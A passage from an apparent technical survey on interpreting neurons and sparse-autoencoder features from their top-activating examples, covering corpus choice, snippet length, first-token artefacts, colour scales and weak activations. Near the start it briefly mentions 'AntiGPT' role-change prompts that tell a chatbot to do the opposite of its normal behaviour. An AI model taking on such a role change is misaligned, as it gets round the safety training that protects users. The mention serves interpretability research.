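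Others routinely make a separate list of top examples for each kind of text. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page hosts SAEs that Andy Arditi released in September 2025 for one of Meta's open models. The interpretation of each feature draws on its 20 strongest examples from 500,000 chat samples and its 20 strongest from 500,000 samples of pretraining text. One feature fires on text about opposites and antonyms in general, but its strongest examples include prompts that tell a chatbot to become "AntiGPT" and do the opposite of what it normally would. Someone who saw only those prompts would probably label the feature as an attempt to get around the model's safety training.

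The language model that labeled these features received the top eight examples from each corpus, but the public pages show only the examples from the pretraining text. If a label doesn't seem to fit the examples on the page, it may be wrong, or it may describe the eight chat examples that aren't shown. Labels would be easier to check if feature viewers showed which corpus each example came from and everything the model received when it wrote the label.

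For SAE features, the corpus also matters earlier, because the SAE is trained on a collection of text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs for a small chat model and finds that those trained on chat data better capture the direction involved in refusing a request. A feature that an SAE never learned can't have top examples in any corpus. An SAE can also learn a feature from chat data that looks meaningless to someone who searches only web pages for its top examples.

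Which corpora to use depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to monitor a chatbot needs to know what a feature does on conversations, so a label that fails on medieval history may be good enough. Someone who wants to claim what the unit represents in general needs corpora that differ as much as possible, ideally including one that wasn't used to write the label. *Position* (2026) argues for this kind of test and warns that methods can create an illusion of understanding when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution it came from. For neuron 221, a search of 58,645 Wikipedia passages was enough to expose the problem.

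## Collecting and displaying text examples: length, truncation and layout

After choosing a corpus, a researcher still has to decide how much of it to search, how long a passage the network reads at once, whether to count the first token, how to score a passage, how much of the passage to display and how to colour it. Two people using the same corpus can label the same unit differently because they made these choices differently.

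### What the network reads and what people see

Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda built in 2022, covers the neurons of 25 language models. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes it as a database of the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens that activate each neuron most. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives the length as 2,048 tokens. The length may depend on the model, since GPT-2 can't read more than 1,024 tokens at once.

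OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 XL, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues built for *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), uses much shorter passages. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which takes its settings from OpenAI's official code, gives the length as 64 tokens. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce collected examples for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their passages are 95 tokens long, but the first 30 tokens are a fixed header that opens a chat.

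Neuronpedia's settings vary from page to page. Its page for one feature of Google's Gemma-2-2B lists 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each. The feature's label, "may", comes from a procedure called *np_max-act*. According to Neuronpedia's page on the procedure, the labelling model sees 24 tokens around the one that activates the feature most strongly, plus that token by itself. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran their models on 256 tokens at a time and cut the results into snippets of 32 tokens.

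| Collection | The network reads | People or the labelling model see | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 64 tokens | 64 tokens | 5 |
| Neuroscope | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Transluce | 30 of header, then up to 65 | up to 65 | 10 to 20 |
| Neuronpedia, one Gemma page | 128 | 24 around the peak | varies |
| Paulo and colleagues | 256 | 32 | 40 |
| GLUScope | up to 1,024 | everything up to two tokens past the peak | 16 |

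The length of the text given to the network affects a unit's activations, because the unit can't respond to text the network never received. Shortening the displayed text doesn't change the activations, but it can remove the text that caused them.

Always using the longest passages is impractical because they produce too much text. Twenty passages of 1,024 tokens come to about 20,000 tokens per neuron, which hardly anyone will read in full, while forty snippets of 32 tokens come to 1,280. Paulo and colleagues write that longer snippets would force them either to show fewer examples or to pay for a much more capable labelling model.

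### How much text to search

Garde and colleagues report that Neuroscope ran its models on 9 billion tokens of web text, 2 billion tokens of the Pile, or 1.7 billion tokens of web text and Python code, depending on each model's training data. GLUScope uses about 20 million tokens. The Gemma page's 16,384 prompts contain about 2.1 million.

The size of the sample affects how extreme the top examples are. Neuronpedia gives the density of that Gemma feature, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.003%, or about 63 tokens out of 2.1 million. Twenty examples would therefore cover about a third of the feature's activations in the sample. Neuroscope shows 20 passages from 9 billion tokens, or one for every 450 million, so they show the neuron at its most extreme. A small sample gives more typical examples but can easily miss rare inputs.

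*From Input to Output* gives two cases of such gaps. For the feature that responds to words for location in several languages, Neuronpedia had 45 examples, most peaking on the English word "the". When the researchers scanned the whole vocabulary using short templates, 22 tokens activated the feature, and none of them appeared in the 45 examples. For another feature, the strongest token in the scan was "endforeach", a PHP keyword, which was also missing from the examples. Such a keyword may hardly occur in a few million tokens of mixed text.

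Paulo and colleagues measured how many features a search can miss altogether. They counted how often each feature in a 131,000-feature SAE, trained on Gemma-2-9B, fired in 10 million tokens. They reported the results as percentages averaged over the model's layers.

| Corpus | Length of each text | Fired fewer than 200 times | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
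| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| The Pile, closer to the SAE's training data | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |

Nearly 20,000 features in a typical layer have no top examples when the examples come from the short texts in RedPajama, a collection of web pages. Someone browsing the features would probably assume these were dead. Using texts as long as those the SAE was trained on reduces the number to about 6,500.

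Very few of the other 13,000 features seem to need a long context to fire. On the Pile (last row of the table), 99% of features fired at least once within 256 tokens, and changing the corpus recovered more features than quadrupling the length did. But a feature that fires weakly in short texts may have its strongest and most typical responses only in long ones.

The size of the SAE matters too. In a smaller SAE for the same model, only about 10% of the 16,000 features fired fewer than 200 times on the RedPajama sample. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. If so, a sample large enough for a smaller SAE may be too small for a larger one.

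### The first token

Most pipelines put a special marker at the start of each text. In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens can't affect the activations at this marker, so they are the same for every text. If a unit's largest activation is at the marker and the viewer includes that position, all the texts tie for first place, and the top examples are whichever texts the software listed first.

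In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found 62 features in a Llama SAE that fire almost exclusively at the marker. These features help the SAE reconstruct the enormous values that many language models produce at the first position. Only 3% of the 62 had a match in an SAE retrained from a different random start, so there is little reason to look for a meaning in each one.

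Skipping the first position mostly solves the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of variance along the single strongest direction falls from 97% to 3%. It doesn't solve the problem in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share is still 99.7%.

How to treat the marker also depends on how the SAE was trained. Paulo and colleagues discarded Gemma's activations at the marker because they had heard that the SAEs were not trained on them. But if an SAE was trained on text that includes the marker, leaving it out causes the first real word to take its place and get the enormous values, as Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Chen's recomputed activations for features on Neuronpedia matched the public ones only when the marker was included.

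Transluce starts every passage with the same 30-token header, which extends the problem from one token to 30 because the header's activations are the same in every passage. The header makes sense because the model is a chatbot and normally receives text inside a chat. But a neuron that responds most to part of the header would again give every passage the same score.

On Neuronpedia's np_max-act page, two Llama features from different layers, labelled "future" and "their", have the same preview, the opening words "She moaned on his", which contains neither label. A peak on the start-of-text marker in both features would explain this, although the labels may come from other examples.

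### One score per passage, and repeated passages

Examples are usually scored by the unit's maximum activation over tokens. This suits a unit that responds to particular words, but some units respond to properties of the whole text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives writing style, subject area and variety of language as examples. If a unit is moderately active throughout every legal document, the maximum falls on whichever word happened to activate the unit most, and the reader will probably try to explain that word.

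Averaging over tokens helps with this but favours short texts, as with BERT's Noun neuron, and it may not be enough. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares two ways of finding the main features of documents with 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. One sums each feature's activations in an ordinary SAE over all the tokens. The other averages the model's activations first and gives the result to an SAE trained on such averages. The second method identified high-level concepts more reliably, though the evidence is a few example documents.

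A viewer also has to handle negative values. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, either of which can be negative. Choi and colleagues therefore list the most positive and most negative activations separately. Gerstner and Schütze separate all four combinations of the two numbers' signs. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights push the model towards the word "again".

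When both numbers are positive, they found no obvious pattern in this neuron's strongest examples, which include "door" and the end of "volcanoes". When both are negative, the product is also positive, and the strongest examples are places where "again" would be a plausible next word, such as after "once". But one of the numbers first passes through a function that never goes below about −0.28, which keeps these products small, so an ordinary list of the highest activations would contain only the examples without a pattern. The readable cases, where both numbers are negative, make up 17% of the neuron's activations.

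Repeated examples can make a pattern look better supported than it is. The public dataset *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* stores 64 examples per neuron in windows of 16 tokens. The first neuron's top two examples have the same activation, 2.478516, and the strongest token in both is "Tri". The activations are identical because neurons in this model's first layer receive only the current token. The rest of the phrase is therefore irrelevant, though one example reads "the Arc de Tri" and may make a reader think of Paris.

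GLUScope lists each text only once, however many high activations it contains. This stops one repetitive document from filling the list, but it also hides how often the neuron fired within a text, and it doesn't remove copies of the same licence or web page footer in separate documents. Merging near-identical snippets and printing the number of copies would be better, because the reader could still see how often each snippet occurred.

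### What a short snippet leaves out

Suppose a unit fires on the word "it", but only if a legal contract began 60 tokens earlier. The following invented text is one of its top examples. Each word is one token, and punctuation doesn't count.

> This agreement is made between Harlow Motors and Dana Reyes on the first of June. Harlow Motors owns a white van with three seats, a roof rack and a dent in the rear door. A mechanic serviced the van in March and replaced two tyres. The tank is full and the key is in the glove box. Dana may drive **it** to work and to the shops but must return the van by noon on Friday.

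With 24 tokens shown around the peak, the reader sees "full and the key is in the glove box. Dana may drive it to work and to the shops but must return the van". This looks like an email between friends. The other top examples might be about a flat, a painting and a horse. The only thing they visibly share is the word "it", so the reader labels the unit "the pronoun *it*".

A 32-token snippet centred on the same word gives the reader a third more text but no more relevant information. It starts at "tyres", four words earlier, and leads to the same label. Even if all 32 tokens came at or before the peak, the snippet would start at "dent in the rear door".

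A 128-token snippet with 64 tokens before the peak includes the opening line, with four tokens to spare. After seeing a few examples that all begin with "This agreement", the reader will probably find the right label. The earlier label would have been wrong about nearly every "it" in the corpus, since most of them aren't in contracts, but the shorter snippets would not have shown this.

About half of a centred 24-token snippet can't contain the cause of the activation, because in a model that reads from left to right, nothing after the peak can affect the activation there. GLUScope instead shows the text up to the peak and only two tokens beyond it. The next word is still worth showing because the model's task is to predict it, and it was the main clue for the "again" neuron.

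All this assumes that the opening line was in the network's input. If a pipeline cuts documents into passages of $L$ tokens at arbitrary places, the opening and the "it" 60 tokens later land in the same passage with probability $(L-60)/L$. That is 6% for the 64-token passages OpenAI used, 53% for 128 tokens, 77% for 256 and 94% for 1,024. Otherwise the unit doesn't activate, and the example doesn't make the list. GLUScope avoids this by keeping the first 1,024 tokens of each document, but then it can't show any text after that point.

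Real units can depend on distant text in the same way. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on unrelated tokens, as long as they are part of a sequence that has already occurred in the text. A snippet that contains only the second occurrence would make the neuron look random. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. A snippet can show the start of a sentence, but readers can't tell how far it is from the start of the text unless the viewer prints the position.

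Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their 32-token snippets will not capture features active over longer contexts, which they leave for future work. They also report that slightly changing the snippet length made little difference to their labels' scores. This is reassuring for most features, but slight changes wouldn't help with the contract unit, as the step from 24 to 32 tokens showed.

For many units, a short snippet is enough. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's pipeline, described a test of GPT-2 features that fire on only a few different tokens. The group placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and a substantial share of the features in early layers still fired. The surrounding text doesn't matter for those features, so a long snippet only gives the reader more chances to find coincidental patterns.

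### Trimming a text to what the unit needs

Instead of fixing one snippet length for every unit, Foote and colleagues measure how much context each example needs. Their method, Neuron to Graph, starts from Neuroscope's 20 passages for a neuron. In each passage it finds the token with the highest activation, at position $e$. It then runs the model on that token alone, on that token and the one before it, and so on, adding one token to the left each time. It stops at the first starting position $s$ for which

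$$\frac{a(e;\, x_s \ldots x_e)}{a(e;\, x_1 \ldots x_e)} \geq 0.5,$$

where $a(e;\,\cdot)$ is the neuron's activation on the token at $e$ when the model reads only the text in the brackets. The result is the shortest run of text that keeps at least half of the original activation.

For the van example, the ratio would stay near zero through the glove box, the tyres and the dent, then jump at the opening line. The trimmed text would be about 60 tokens long, and a reader could tell from its length alone that the neuron's activation depends on something far back. Neuron to Graph then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones the activation depends on, tries likely substitutes for those, and merges the results from all the passages into a graph of tokens that people can read or search.

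Foote and colleagues applied this to a small six-layer model. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, activation recovers more slowly in later layers as context is restored, so neurons in those layers need more context. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to text like "category: reptiles", but it also depends on "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae, appearing any distance earlier in the text. A 24-token snippet would always show the category line but would show the family name only in short articles.

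The threshold of one half, which they chose by trial, can hide some of the context that affects a unit's activation. Suppose the contract unit has an activation of 8 in contracts but 5 on any "it" that follows "may drive". Trimming stops after two words because 5 is more than half of 8, so the result omits the contract. Printing the activation at every length, as Foote and colleagues do for some neurons, would show the second jump, from 5 to 8.

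Each trimmed text has a new first token. Unless the start-of-text marker stays in front, that token may get the enormous values the marker normally has, and the activations may be wrong for a reason unrelated to context. This matters most for the shortest texts, where trimming begins.

To test the graphs, Foote and colleagues built each one from ten of the 20 passages and used it to predict where the neuron would fire strongly in the other ten. In the first layer, the graphs found 84% of the strong activations, and 67% of their predictions were correct. In the last layer, they found 68%, and 38% of their predictions were correct. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract things, which can be expressed in too many different words for ten passages to cover. So trimming shows how much context an example needs, but it can't make up for having too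 few examples.

### How the colour scale can mislead

When a viewer colours tokens by activation, its appearance depends on which activation gets the darkest shade. Suppose a unit has activations of 10, 4 and 1 on three words in one passage, and 1, 0.4 and 0.1 on three words in another. If the darkest shade marks the highest activation in each passage, the two look identical, although the unit is ten times as active in the first. If it marks the unit's overall maximum, the second passage looks almost blank.

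Restarting the scale for each passage makes it easy to find the relevant word in a weak example, while a shared scale shows that the example is weak. A separate scale for each passage becomes misleading when the passages vary a lot in strength and the viewer doesn't show the numbers. In GLUScope, hovering over a token shows its exact value.

Labelling models have the same problem when they receive marked words instead of colours. Chen describes a rule in Neuronpedia's software that marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's own maximum. This rule would mark the first two words in both passages above. If the threshold were 0.3 times the unit's maximum instead, the second passage would have no marks.

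Choi and colleagues adjust their threshold so that the labelling model always has at least three highlighted tokens to describe. But if a neuron responds to only one word, two neighbouring tokens with weak activations may get the same highlighting, and the neuron can look as if it detects a phrase.

### What to check on a dashboard

Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the corpus and the sampling of examples affected label scores more than the SAE's architecture did.

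A useful first check is to compare the dashboard's text length with the length used to train the SAE. For one GPT-2 feature, Neuronpedia lists an SAE context size of 64 tokens but dashboard prompts of 128, so the second half of every prompt lies at positions outside the SAE's training range. The Gemma feature's page has no configuration entry, so the reader has to find the training length elsewhere. Another useful check is to multiply the number of prompts by their length and by the feature's density, which estimates the number of active tokens in the sample. If that is only a few dozen, the absence of some kind of example is very weak evidence that the feature doesn't respond to it.

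The label may be based on less text than the page displays. Neuronpedia names the labelling procedure under the label, and the procedure's page gives the window size. A related procedure, *np_max-act-logits*, uses the same 24 tokens but adds the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, which can help when the cause lies outside the window. If a label names only a common word, such as "may" or "it", it is worth opening several full passages and looking well to the left of the peak.

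It is harder to find out how a viewer treats the first token, ties and duplicates, because the answer is often only in the code. If the examples include several identical scores, peaks at the very start of the text, or a passage that also appears under unrelated features, there is reason to suspect the pipeline before trying to interpret the unit. If the viewer shows only cropped text, without positions or activation values, a reader can't rule out these problems without running the model again.

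## What the highest activations leave out

Even with a well-chosen corpus and a careful viewer, a list of top examples shows only a unit's strongest responses. Weaker responses may have a larger combined effect on the network and may come from a different kind of input.

### How much of a unit's effect the top images carry

Oikarinen and Weng tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by setting one channel at a time to zero. They ran 50,000 validation images through each altered network and recorded how its accuracy and loss changed on each image. The loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the right answer.

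Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\ell(x)$ be its loss. Let $c_{-k}(x)$ and $\ell_{-k}(x)$ be the same quantities with channel $k$ set to zero. The channel's impact on the image is

$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c(x) - c_{-k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} c(x')} + \frac{\ell_{-k}(x) - \ell(x)}{\sum_{x'} \ell(x')}\right).$$

A positive impact means that the channel helps the network on that image. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated what share of the total impact comes from the top of the ranking. They call this share Top Impact:

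$$\text{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation, $N$ is the number of images, and $\beta$ is the fraction of them that we count. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$.

| Images counted | Share of all images | Top Impact, all channels | First layer | Last block of layers |
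|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 0.319% | 2.007% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

MILAN, an automatic labelling method, uses only the top 15 images for each unit. Each of those images has about nine times the effect of the average image (0.258 ÷ 0.03 = 8.6), but there are too few of them to account for much of the total effect. The effect per image falls steadily down the ranking, and images in the bottom half have less than half the average effect.

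Top Impact ignores the sign of each impact, so it measures how much a channel changes the network's answers, whether or not the change improves them. If zeroing a channel raises the loss slightly on 1,000 images and lowers it equally on another 1,000, all 2,000 count toward its effect, even though the overall loss doesn't change. Some of the effect in the lower half of the ranking may come from small changes like these that cancel out.

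A label can still be right when Top Impact is low. If the top 15 images all show snow and the next 20,000 do too, the 15 are a good sample. The label is wrong only if the images lower down show something else.

### What the weaker responses look like

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of unit 136 in ResNet-50's last block into eight equal steps and counted which ImageNet classes appeared in each. At high activations the images mostly belong to classes related to snow and skiing, but at lower activations many show dog-like animals. The older labelling methods they tested, which concentrate on the strongest activations, missed the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds at every level, though to different kinds of bird.

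The two roles of unit 136 may be less separate than they look. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a husky in snow is labeled only as a husky. If many of the dogs are in snow, the unit may only be detecting snow. Comparing its activation on dogs photographed with and without snow would show whether it also responds to the dogs.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, for which 59 of the 60 top-activating images show Monarch butterflies. But their corpus contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the list leaves out 95% of them, and 72 don't activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, nearly all the images above it show something else. This is partly because fewer than two in every 1,000 images show Monarchs, so even if only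 a small share of the other images pass the threshold, they far outnumber the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues suspect that the unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

People who have studied a unit's top images also struggle to predict its weaker responses. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed crowd workers the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were also extreme examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates the unit more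 than 99% of the others do.

Some decline is expected, because the test gets harder as the two images' activations become more similar. Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the less extreme images might reflect a separate type of behaviour, which would make the test unfair. They found that activations form one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the less extreme and most extreme images probably reflect the same type of behaviour. But a smooth distribution can still contain two kinds of input if their activations overlap.

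### Describing a unit with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. It predicts the unit's activation on image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image and $w_i$ is its weight. The probabilities come either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method fits the weights to images from the entire activation range. It adds concepts one at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would barely improve the predictions. Units in ResNet-50's last block needed between four and five concepts on average.

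Suppose the explanation for unit 136 were "2 × snow + 1 × dog" (the weights are invented). An empty ski slope would score 2, a dog on a lawn 1, and a dog in the snow 3. The label "snow or dog" would apply equally to all three. Researchers can also test the weighted sum by checking whether dogs in snow activate the unit most. If they don't, the formula is wrong, even if both concepts matter.

Linear explanations predict activations better than the older labels do. For ResNet-50's last block, the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out images averaged 0.38, about twice that of the best older method. Some of this lead may come from using related SigLIP models to write the explanations and to score them. With a scoring model from another family, the correlation fell to 0.30, which was still the highest. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced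 Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, also found linear explanations the best overall when people judged which images contained the concepts.

A harder test replaces the unit's real activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's loss changes. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02 or less, on a scale where always using the unit's mean activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. So even a description fitted to the whole range of activations misses most of what these units do. Oikarinen and Weng think a large part of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

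### Biases that appear in the middle of the range

Top examples can also hide a shortcut that a classifier has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed this with a network trained to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, they put squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then looked at the output unit for "square", whose activation is the network's score for that class.

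The six images with the highest scores were all large squares, and their positions didn't reveal that the network had learned to expect squares on the left. Of six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left. Six images is a tiny sample, but the researchers had introduced the bias themselves, so they knew the top images didn't show it.

O'Mahony and colleagues then used mid-range images to correct biases in real photographs. The task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. For each class, they took the 2,000 images with scores closest to zero. They removed the images whose label didn't match a second model's prediction, which left 2,160, and sorted these into three clusters.

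One cluster contained many blond people with short hair or other features that people associate with men. This exposed the link between blondness and gender, whereas clustering the entire training set did not. When the researchers used the cluster to retrain the network's final layer, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.8% to 85.5%. They did the same with Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

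These gains show that mid-range images are useful, but the CelebA experiment compared them with the whole dataset, not with the top images. Only the experiment with shapes directly shows a bias that appears in lower-scoring images but not in the top ones. Output units are also a favourable case, because a score near zero usually means that the classifier is close to its decision threshold, where its mistakes are concentrated. The images selected from CelebA made up about 2% of the training set but accounted for 55% of the network's errors on it. Hidden units have no such threshold, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

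### Two SAE features that loosen

At lower activations, SAE features often stay on roughly the same subject but become less specific. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their viewer lets people choose an activation range and read examples from it.

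One feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, with peaks on words like "bombs" and "weapons". At lower activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, the peaks are on "troops", "threat" and "operation", in passages about international conflict more generally. The label "nuclear weapons" would be too narrow for these passages.

Another feature's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples include SpaceShipOne, the Huygens probe and Star Trek fans, but also "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. This last example suggests that the feature responds partly to the word and not only to the spacecraft, much as "docked her pay" did in the first invented corpus.

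Weakly activating examples can also be hard to interpret. One snippet includes the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this to mean the aircraft carrier, but it could just as easily mean the starship from Star Trek, which would fit the spacecraft theme.

### Whether weak activations matter

Kerrigan and colleagues say that a feature's low activations tend to be noisier and less important than its high ones, and suggest giving more weight to the high ones. If that is right, top examples leave out little that is important.

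This is more plausible for SAE features than for ResNet-50's channels. Kerrigan's SAE allows only eight of its 6,144 features to be active on any token, so the average feature is exactly zero on 99.87% of tokens. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already zero, so if a feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, its entire effect comes from those inputs and its Top Impact reaches 100% at $\beta = 0.001$. SAE features mostly lack the long tail of weak responses that dominates the ResNet-50 table.

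But if a feature fires often, a short list can still miss most of its activations. The rest may be like the top 20, or they may fit the feature's apparent meaning more loosely, as they do for the Space Shuttle feature.

Some weak activations may also be a by-product of the SAE's design. Kerrigan's SAE activates eight features on every token, even when fewer are relevant, so the weakest may be active mainly to bring the total to eight. Other SAEs let the number vary, so this argument applies less to them.

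La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) provide evidence for both views in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They divided the non-zero activations of units in a scene-recognition network into five bands, from weakest to strongest. For each band, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the active regions of the images.

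In the lowest band, 93% of units got a vague label such as "black or blue or grey". The method gave similar labels to untrained networks, so activations in this band look like noise. The share of units with vague labels fell to 37% in the second band and 1% in the third. Most of the range, including activations well below the top, therefore did better than the untrained baseline.

"Weak" here has to mean close to zero rather than low. In a network whose units could also take negative values, the vague labels were concentrated in the middle band, around zero, and only 5% of units had a vague label in the lowest band. A unit's most negative activations may be as meaningful as its highest, but an ordinary list of top examples leaves them out.

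La Rosa and colleagues also removed each band of activations and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Removing the lowest band changed 9.7% of predictions, and removing any other band changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They concluded that the network uses the full range of activations. However, removing just the strongest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as removing a whole band. So a strong activation seems to matter much more than a typical weak one, as in the ResNet-50 table.

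The lowest band is the most puzzling, because removing it affects the network even though its labels look like noise. Later layers may have adapted to a background of small values, so that removing many of them at once disturbs the sums. Or the activations may mean something that isn't on the list of concepts. Measuring the effect on the output can't distinguish these explanations.

La Rosa and colleagues also judged about 85% of units polysemantic over the whole range of activations, compared with 31% in earlier work that considered only the highest. Part of the increase comes from the method, because a unit counts as polysemantic unless the labels for all five bands are related, and five labels give more chances for a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective.

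### How to settle it for a given unit

A researcher can start by reading examples from several activation levels, mixed with inputs on which the unit is inactive, without knowing which are which. Sampling only near the top isn't enough. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 texts from across the top 1% of activations, which is far better than taking the top 20 but still leaves out the other 99%.

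If the weaker examples share a looser form of the top theme, such as conflict where the top examples are about nuclear weapons, a broader label may be enough. If they have a clear theme of their own, the label needs a second part. If readers can't tell them from inactive inputs, they may be noise, or they may follow a pattern that people can't see.

To test whether the network uses the weak activations, a researcher can choose a threshold and randomly shuffle the values below it, including zeros, between inputs, while leaving the values above it unchanged. The network still receives the same small values, but they no longer depend on the input. If its loss barely changes, the weak activations carry little information that the network uses, and a label based on the strong ones is probably adequate. If the loss clearly rises, the label leaves out information the network uses. Shuffling is more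 informative than setting the weak values to zero, which also removes any background activation that later layers rely on.

Shuffling one unit at a time could miss information that is spread over many units. A hundred features might each respond weakly to errors in computer code, with none mattering much alone. Shuffling the weak activations of all the features at once would reveal this, although it wouldn't show which features were responsible.

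Tests of this kind need care in language models because the values at the first token are enormous. Delisle and Tan found that choosing features by their ablation effect (how much the output changes when a feature is removed) often selects those that help reconstruct these values. If a feature's strongest activations are all at the first token, removing them may have a huge effect and make its weaker activations look unimportant by comparison. Researchers should therefore measure the effects at the first token separately before comparing activation levels.

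## Reading a pattern without seeing what is not there

Even if a researcher collects a unit's examples carefully, someone still has to read them and decide what they have in common. The reader may see a pattern that is only a coincidence, or stop at the first label that fits. The researcher may then publish only the units whose examples look good, which hides how often the reading failed.

### How often chance produces a pattern

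Examples drawn at random can contain a real pattern by chance. Suppose a reader would notice any of 20 unrelated themes, such as cooking, football or military history, and each theme occurs in 5% of the sentences in a corpus. In ten random sentences, any one theme has only a 1.2% chance of appearing three or more times, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 21%. A reader who finds three sentences about football has found a real pattern, but it has nothing to do with the unit because the sentences were drawn at random.

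The definition of a pattern makes a big difference. If five of the ten sentences had to share a theme, the 21% would fall to about 1 in 800. Bolukbasi and colleagues required three, and both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets.

Now imagine someone browsing 50 units that mean nothing, so that each unit's top ten are no more alike than a random draw. At a rate of 14%, about seven of the units will look interpretable. The chance of finding none is

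$$(1 - 0.14)^{50} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 1 in 1,900. The chance of finding at least three, which is enough to fill a figure in a paper, is 98%. Twelve or more would turn up only 4% of the time. So if 12 of 50 randomly chosen units have a clear pattern, that is some evidence of meaning. Three striking units are worth little unless the paper says how many others the researcher looked at.

These numbers are rough because the 14% comes from 4 sets out of 29. The true rate could easily be from 6% to 31%, or between 3 and 15 false patterns in 50 units. A single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, so someone who reads alone should expect about 16 false patterns in 50 units.

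Repeating the search in different ways makes false patterns more likely. Leavitt and Morcos warn that judging pictures by eye adds "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small choices a researcher can change after seeing the result. Someone who finds nothing in the top ten may try the top twenty, rank by the mean instead of the maximum, or switch to another corpus. Three independent attempts would raise the 14% chance to 36%. Real attempts overlap, so the increase is smaller, but readers can't allow for attempts the paper doesn't mention.

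### Random directions in a trained network

A null baseline runs the same procedure where there is nothing to find. One kind uses random sets of examples to show how often ten randomly chosen texts would seem to have a pattern. Other baselines randomize something else to test other explanations.

| What is random | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The examples | People find a pattern in any ten texts |
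| The direction, in a trained network | Almost any direction in the layer would show a pattern |
| The network's weights | The pattern was in the input before any training |
| The vector for each occurrence of a token | The scoring method gives high scores to anything |

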